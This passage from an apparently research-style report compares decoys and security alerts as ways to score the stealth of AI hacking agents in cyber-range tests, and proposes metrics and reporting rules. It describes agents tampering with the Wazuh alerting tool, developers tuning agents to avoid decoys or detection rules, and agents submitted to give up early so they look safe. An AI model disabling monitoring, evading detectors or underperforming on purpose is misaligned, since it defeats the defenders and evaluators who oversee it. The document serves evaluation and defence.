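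In eight of the ten corporate experiments, attackers took over Velociraptor with passwords already set up on it, then used it to run commands on the other machines, apparently without being instructed to. To a network tool, this traffic looked like legitimate administration. Two of the attackers also tampered with Wazuh, and one searched more than 48,000 stored alerts for usernames. An agent that can disable the alerting tool can improve its own score, so evaluators need to copy alerts and decoy logs immediately to a machine the agent can't reach.

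Early detection did not prevent harm. The attacker that the defender noticed after 8 minutes went on to take over all 12 machines. On the military range, the network's internal barriers contained nearly all the attackers, whether or not the defender noticed them. Balassone and colleagues found that changing the passwords on security tools beforehand mattered more than detecting the attacker quickly.

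Alias Robotics, the company that developed alias2-mini, led the study. A language model drafted each experiment's report from the logs, and a person then checked it. The results are still useful evidence that alerts, a defender's attention and the outcome of an attack can diverge widely.

### Where each method is stronger

| | Decoys | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss | an agent that never reaches or chooses a decoy | an action that matches no rule or looks like normal administration |
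| Detail per run | often one touch or none | many events, from several phases |
| Cost | little software, but work to make decoys believable and replace them | free or commercial tools, plus work to set them up and sort the alerts |
| Repeatability | good until agents learn the decoys | good only with a fixed version, rules and settings |
| Transfer to other networks | depends on where the decoys are | depends on the products, rules and normal activity |
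| Tuning an agent to the test | harder if the decoys are private and change | easy if the developer has the same tool |

The best argument for alerts is that they cover activity nowhere near a decoy. In run 8 of the invented table, the agent reached its objective without touching a decoy but set off an alert. Alerts can also help distinguish between agents when every agent touches a decoy, as in Tracebit's ARTEX test, and the touch share can't separate them. One agent might set off alerts in three steps of its attack and another in 15, and the severity of those alerts adds more detail. Many companies have alerting tools but no decoys, so an alert score may also be closer to what they would experience.

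The weakness of rules is that they often detect a particular method rather than the attacker's goal. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) gives an example from Picus Labs, part of a company that sells attack simulations. Security products blocked Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, 94 percent of the time when it copied passwords from the part of memory where attackers usually look. They blocked it 17 percent of the time when it used other parts of memory, and 3 percent when it read passwords from the Windows registry, a database of settings.

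These are blocking rates, and the alert rates may be higher because a product can issue an alert without blocking anything. But they suggest that an agent could get a much better alert score by changing its method while stealing the same passwords. This is the best case for decoys, because if one of those passwords is a decoy, a login with it counts as a touch no matter how the agent obtained it.

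Picus also found that security products stopped only about 10 percent of attempts to map a network, compared with 85 to 90 percent of attempts to move between machines or gain higher privileges. If alerts follow a similar pattern, decoys will be most useful early in an intrusion, when agents are mapping the network. An evaluator with a limited budget might put fake machines and keys where agents look first, and rely more on alerts for later phases.

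The difference in cost between decoys and alerts is not clear-cut. OpenCanary and Wazuh are both free, so the main expense is labour. Most of the labour for decoys is planting and checking them. With alerts, someone has to work out which ones the agent caused and whether several of them refer to the same action. This work can be expensive enough that Forrester published a tool for estimating what each product in MITRE's 2024 evaluation round would cost to use.

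A decoy test can often run again with the same files and the same threshold for a touch. Repeating an alert test also requires the same version of the security software. Balassone and colleagues used Wazuh 4.3.10, while *From Noise to Signal* used a test release of 4.14.2, so a difference between their alert counts could come from the rules that shipped with each version. Tests that use automatically updated commercial products are even harder to repeat, because the old version may no longer be available when the next agent is tested.

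Neither score applies directly to another network. A touch share depends on where the decoys are placed as well as on the agent's caution. Alert results are more likely to hold on a network with the same product and settings, and a defender can check whether those match. But the defender also needs to know how many alerts ordinary work triggers on that network, since even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare.

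A developer could tune an agent to pass either test. *Say Shibboleth* notes that attack agents can recognise honeypots and avoid them. A developer could encourage this by penalising an agent during training for every decoy it touches. Testing the agent on new decoys would show whether it had only learned to avoid the old ones. To avoid alerts, the developer can install the same security product and repeat an attack until no rule fires. The agent would then be stealthier against that product, but perhaps not against others. I think decoys are harder to tune against, provided the evaluators keep them private, because an evaluator can replace fake files much more easily than a commercial product's detection rules.

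### Alerts and touches in the ten invented runs

The ten invented runs show how the two methods can complement each other.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Touched a decoy | 4 runs (1, 3, 5, 6) | 2 runs (2, 4) |
| Touched no decoy | 1 run (8) | 3 runs (7, 9, 10) |

Decoys recorded six of the ten runs and alerts recorded five, and together they recorded seven. Of the three runs that neither method recorded, only run 7 was a successful intrusion. Therefore, 1 in 10 runs succeeded without any signal, with a Wilson interval of 2 to 40 percent.

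A defender still may not have been able to stop all of the other six successful attacks. In run 6, the agent touched a decoy only after reaching its objective, and the table doesn't show when the alerts in runs 6 and 8 occurred. If those alerts also came after the agents had reached their objectives, three of the seven successful agents finished before any warning.

Evaluators know how many attacks took place on a range, but a company doesn't know how many it has faced. It might want to estimate how many intrusions it missed from the overlap between those its decoys detected and those its alerts detected. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another group. If 80 percent of the new group have marks, the first catch probably contained about 80 percent of all the fish.

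In the invented table, alerts recorded five runs, and decoys recorded four of those, or 80 percent. If decoys catch 80 percent of all runs, the six they caught imply a total of 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5. Seven runs set off at least one of the two, so the estimate for runs missed by both is half a run, while the actual number is three. Using only the seven successful runs doesn't help much, because the estimate is then a quarter of a run and the actual number is one.

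The method assumes that decoys and alerts detect runs independently, so that a run that sets off an alert is no more likely than any other to touch a decoy. This is unlikely to be true of intrusions. An agent that scans every machine and tries every password will tend to trigger both, while an agent that goes straight to its target may trigger neither. A single action can also trigger both, such as a login attempt on a fake server that a network tool is monitoring. Both also have little time to detect a run that ends after five minutes.

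A larger invented example shows how serious the error can be. Suppose 100 intrusions are careless and 100 are careful. Each detector catches 80 percent of the careless group and 10 percent of the careful group, independently within each group. On average, both detectors catch the same 65 intrusions, decoys alone catch 25 and alerts alone catch another 25. The overlap method estimates that about 10 intrusions went unseen, but the real number is 85. Of those, 81 are careful intrusions, the kind a defender most needs to know about.

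The estimate can also be too high. If agents that search through files tend to touch decoys, and agents that exploit software tend to set off alerts, the overlap will be small, which raises the estimate. A company can't tell from the overlap alone whether its estimate is too high or too low.

Nobody appears to have published a study that recorded both decoy touches and conventional alerts during the same AI attacks. Ghifiardi used OpenCanary in three of the four studies in *Optional Traps*, but OpenCanary's alerts came from the decoys, so there was no separate detector to compare them with. Balassone and colleagues had conventional security tools but reported no decoys.

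Such a study would need many more than ten runs. In the invented table, alerts occurred in four of the six runs with a touch and in one of the four without, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time if alerts and touches were unrelated.

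## Combining the measures into a stealth score

A set of runs shows how often each agent reached its objective, how often it touched a decoy, and when and in which phase it did so. Many readers will want a single number. There is no published standard for deriving one from decoy contact, so evaluators have to borrow methods from elsewhere. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives general advice on indices, such as those that rank countries by their use of technology. The closest precedent in security is *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), which scores the stealth of AI attackers with a panel of language models instead of decoys.

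### What the score is for

The OECD advises deciding what an index is for before choosing what goes into it. For example, if an AI company wants to rank two models to decide which needs tighter access controls, a single stealth score may be enough, provided both models attacked the same cyber range with the same decoys.

Tracking models over time takes at least two figures, because a headline score can rise when models succeed more often or when they avoid decoys more often. Suppose an older model succeeds in 20 percent of its runs and a newer one in 60 percent, and each avoids the decoys in half of its successes. The share of runs that succeed without first touching a decoy triples, from 10 to 30 percent, although the newer model is no better at avoiding them. Such a rise in ability is realistic. Tracebit reports that, in its tests of 26 models, privilege escalation was rare in early releases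 but routine for several newer ones.

A company judging its own risk needs to know how often an agent would finish before its staff could respond. This depends on how quickly the staff respond, so a ranking of models doesn't provide it.

### A profile of separate measures

Evaluators can publish the measures side by side without combining them. In the next table, agent A is the agent from the ten invented runs. Agent B, also invented, has ten runs on the same range. It reaches the objective once, at minute 25, without touching a decoy. In another run it touches a decoy at minute 3, during discovery, and gets no further. In the other eight it gives up during discovery without touching a decoy. The brackets contain 95 percent Wilson intervals.

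| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the objective | 7 of 10 (40–89%) | 1 of 10 (2–40%) |
| Touched a decoy at any time | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | 1 of 10 (2–40%) |
| Reached the objective with no earlier touch | 3 of 10 (11–60%) | 1 of 10 (2–40%) |
| Successes that had no earlier touch | 3 of 7 (16–75%) | 1 of 1 (21–100%) |
| Median first-touch time | 9 minutes | not reached within 60 minutes |
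| Phases of first touches | 2 discovery, 2 credential access, 2 lateral movement | 1 discovery |

For their 20 experiments, Balassone and colleagues reported separate results for the outcome, the time to detection and how closely the agent imitated its assigned hacking group. Early detection did not prevent harm in those experiments, which a single score would have hidden.

A chart can make the profile easier to read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on agents, recommends plotting risk against usefulness instead of using single bars. Here, evaluators could put the share of runs that succeeded on one axis and the share of successes with no earlier touch on the other. Agent A would be at 70 and 43 percent, and agent B at 10 and 100 percent.

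A profile doesn't settle which agent is stealthier, and anyone quoting it can pick the row that suits them.

### Untouched success as the headline

If evaluators want one figure, the best candidate is the untouched success rate:

untouched success rate = runs that reached the objective with no earlier touch / all valid runs

Agent A gets through unnoticed 30 percent of the time and agent B 10 percent, so a defender has more to fear from A. Agent B looks stealthier by touch share, with 10 percent to A's 60 percent, mainly because it gives up so early.

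Ten runs are not enough to be sure of that. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the probability that A's true touch share is higher than B's is 99 percent, but the probability that its true untouched success rate is higher is only 84 percent. If the true untouched success rates were 30 and 10 percent, evaluators would need about 60 runs per agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

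Dawson and Wood found a similar reversal with real models. They had eight models attack 14 small web applications, each designed so that an agent could solve it either discreetly or recklessly. Three language models read the full record of each run and voted on whether the agent had been stealthy. The main measure, the safe success rate, is the share of valid runs in which the agent solved the task and the majority judged it stealthy. It has the same form as the untouched success rate, but uses the vote instead of contact with decoys to judge stealth.

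The table shows four of the eight models. The last column gives the rate recalculated from the published results for each task, so that all 14 tasks count equally.

| Model | Tasks solved | Solves judged stealthy | Safe success rate, as published | Safe success rate, tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 66% | 53.8% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 57% | 52.5% | 44% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 85% | 40.0% | 40% |
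| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 85% | 34.8% | 30% |

Trinity had the highest average stealth score on solved runs, but it tied for last on safe success because it solved so few tasks. Dawson and Wood suggest that some models avoid reckless actions partly by avoiding difficult ones.

Even this simple percentage depends on how the tasks are weighted. Some models had more runs than others, and the extra runs were not spread evenly over the tasks. Dawson and Wood argue that the unequal run counts don't bias the comparison because each rate uses the model's own total, but that doesn't correct for the uneven spread. Opus had 70 of its 117 runs on the seven tasks where it had at least one safe success, while Nemotron had 35 of its 70 runs on the same seven. Weighting the tasks equally cuts Opus's lead over Nemotron from 14 percentage points to 5.

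The votes are also weaker evidence of detection than a decoy's log. The judges could read the agent's commands and reasoning, which a defender couldn't, and they penalised actions such as deleting users' accounts, which are harmful as well as conspicuous. All three judges were among the eight models under test. They agreed unanimously in 88 percent of runs, but Dawson and Wood acknowledge that this doesn't show the votes were accurate, and they haven't yet compared them with human experts' votes.

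The untouched success rate assumes that a defender can act as soon as an agent touches a decoy. For a company that needs *r* minutes to respond, evaluators can also count successes in which the head start was shorter than *r*. Agent A's rate is 30 percent for an instant response and 50 percent for a 15-minute one. If the alarm takes another five minutes to arrive, the rate rises to 60 percent. Agent B's rate is 10 percent in all three cases. This version is the most useful for judging risk because each defender can use their own response time.

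### A weighted index

Evaluators could instead combine the first-touch time, touch share and phase into an index between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more stealth:

index = *w*₁ × *m*/60 + *w*₂ × (1 − touch share) + *w*₃ × *p*

Here *m* is the median first-touch time in minutes, or 60 if the agent touched a decoy in fewer than half of its runs. The phase score *p* is the average over all first touches, with 0 for discovery, 0.5 for credential access and 1 for lateral movement. This assumes that an agent is stealthier if it gets further before revealing itself. The three weights add up to 1.

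For agent A, the three parts are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.50. For agent B, they are 1, 0.90 and 0.

| Method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 20% time, 20% touch share, 60% phase | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights, parts multiplied instead of added | 0.31 | 0 |

Agent B wins with equal weights but loses when phase counts for 60 percent. No statistical test can show which weights are right, because weights are "essentially value judgements", as the OECD puts it, and that includes equal weights. Equal weights favour the touch share in this index, because any agent that touches a decoy in fewer than half of its runs also gets full marks for time.

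The last row uses a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three parts. In a sum, a good result on one part can make up for a bad one on another, and the OECD recommends geometric means to limit this. But a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, and agent B's zero comes from one touch in one run. If that touch had happened during lateral movement, agent B would have scored about 0.97 by either method.

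The score also depends on how the measures are scaled. If the time limit were two hours and neither agent touched another decoy, the 60 in the formula would become 120, and Agent A's score with equal weights would fall from 0.350 to 0.325 without any change in its behaviour.

Evaluators who still want an index can test how much the ranking depends on the weights, a check the OECD calls sensitivity analysis. There are 66 ways to divide 100 percent among the three parts in steps of ten. Agent B leads in 52 of them, agent A leads in 13, and they tie in one. Publishing these counts would be more honest than publishing the two scores alone.

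The weights have to stay the same from one round to the next if the index is used to track changes over time. Even then, the index is a poor headline measure because it leaves out whether the attack succeeded. Weighted scores may suit narrower jobs. *PHANTOM*, for example, combines four measures into a "Believability Score" for decoys. This score could help evaluators check their decoys before a test, but it doesn't measure an intruder's behaviour.

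### Adding alerts without double counting

Suppose an agent tries to log in to a fake server. The server records a touch and a network tool issues an alert. If evaluators add touches and alerts, this command counts twice, while a command that reads a fake secret without triggering an alert counts once.

Evaluators can avoid double counting by counting signalled commands instead of adding touches and alerts. A command is signalled if it touches a decoy, sets off an alert that meets a severity threshold chosen beforehand, or does both. If three of an agent's 40 commands touch decoys and six set off such alerts, but two commands do both, the agent has seven signalled commands, not nine. When several commands together set off one alert, as with repeated failed logins, evaluators can assign the alert to the command that completed the pattern, because the defender would have had no warning before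 then.

The same rule applies to whole runs, so a run with both a touch and an alert counts once. The counterpart of the untouched success rate is the share of runs that succeeded with no earlier touch or alert. For agent A, this share is between 10 and 30 percent, depending on when the alerts in runs 6 and 8 occurred.

Touches and alerts may measure different things even if they are correlated, so a correlation alone is not a reason to drop one of them. The OECD gives the example of two indicators of how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms that use it and the share that have a website, which may also do so despite a correlation of 0.88. Evaluators can therefore publish the combined count along with the number of commands that caused only a touch, only an alert, or both.

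All of these designs need to report success separately, because it affects which defence would work. A faster response to decoy alarms could stop most attacks by an agent that always succeeds but usually touches a decoy first. It would not help against an agent that seldom succeeds but never touches a decoy, even if both agents succeed without touching one equally often. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, similarly recommends separating what an agent attempted, what it completed, whether it followed the rules and what outsiders could verify.

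### How people could game the score

A developer can train an agent to avoid decoys it has seen before. Evaluators can again counter this by keeping a private set of decoys and rotating it. They can also publish a practice set and report scores on both sets, since a much higher untouched success rate on the practice set would suggest that the agent had learned those decoys. The private set lasts longer if evaluators tell developers only the final score, and not which decoys their agent touched.

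Evaluators can also place decoys to get the answer they want. A company that sells decoys benefits from a high touch share and can put a fake key on the only route to the objective. An AI company that wants its model to look easy to catch has the same incentive, while a seller of attack software would prefer decoys in places its agent never visits. The bias needn't be deliberate. Tracebit says its engineers test a new deception technique, check whether the attacker's score changed, and then adjust the technique, drop it or build it into the product. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but decoys chosen because they worked on certain models will exaggerate how often those models touch decoys in general.

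To prevent this, evaluators can fix the decoys' positions, the threshold for a touch and the headline measure before the first scored run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI tests, recommends registering the reporting plan and the intended comparisons in advance. It also helps if someone with no stake in the result places the decoys. Afterwards, evaluators can recalculate the score, leaving out one decoy at a time. Suppose the agents in runs 1, 2 and 3 of the invented table all touched the same fake file and no other decoy. Leaving out that file would lower the touch share from 60 to 30 percent and raise the untouched success rate from 30 to 60 percent.

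Some stealth scores give high marks to an agent that does nothing. An idle agent has a touch share of zero, which looks like perfect stealth. It also gets full marks for time and touch share in the weighted index, and its phase score can't be calculated because it has no first touch. Evaluators can catch this flaw by applying any proposed formula to a hypothetical agent that never issues a command. The untouched success rate passes this test because the idle agent scores zero.

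A company that wants to show its model is safe benefits from a low untouched success rate, so it has a reason to submit an agent that gives up easily. Publishing the success rate beside it exposes part of the problem. If the model succeeds far more often in a control run where it is told to keep going, the low score probably reflects a lack of effort.

### What to report

Published tests of AI agents often leave out details readers need to interpret a score. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave eight agent benchmarks an average of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosure, and 0.66 to four older benchmarks that don't involve agents. This small pilot study doesn't establish how high a realistic score would be. It was prompted by two results for nominally the same model on the same coding test, which differed by about ten percentage points with no clear way to tell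 which to cite. One result used the official software for running the agent, and the other used a custom version.

How evaluators access a model can matter just as much. When Dawson and Wood first tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary, a content filter interfered and the agent did nothing in 50 of 70 runs. With direct access and special permission for security work, they obtained 69 usable runs. They also excluded Claude Opus 5, which refused every time. The final ranking therefore covers only models that attempted the task, which readers couldn't tell from the ranking alone.

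A decoy score needs at least the following information:

- **Decoys:** the type, number and position of each, the phase it was meant for, and how many runs touched it. Evaluators can withhold the details of private decoys until they retire them.
- **Touch threshold:** whether listing, reading or using counts for each type of decoy, and how the score treats touches after the objective.
- **Instructions:** the full prompt, including whether it asked the agent to be stealthy or warned it about decoys. The prompts in *StealthBench* never mentioned stealth, while Tracebit's July study asked for it.
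- **Agent and range:** the exact model version, its tools and software, the route of access, the starting foothold, the objective, and the limits on time and tokens.
- **Exclusions:** the number of runs started, the number excluded for each reason, and the highest and lowest scores that the missing runs could have produced.
- **Results:** the counts behind every percentage, with 95 percent intervals, and separate figures for success, touches and untouched success.
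- **Alerts, if the score includes them:** the product, version, rules and severity threshold, and how many commands caused both an alert and a touch.
- **Control results:** the outcomes of the runs without decoys, the deliberately noisy and quiet scripts, and the runs with only legitimate activity.
- **Records:** a table with one row per run, and the logs from which others could recalculate the score with a different formula.
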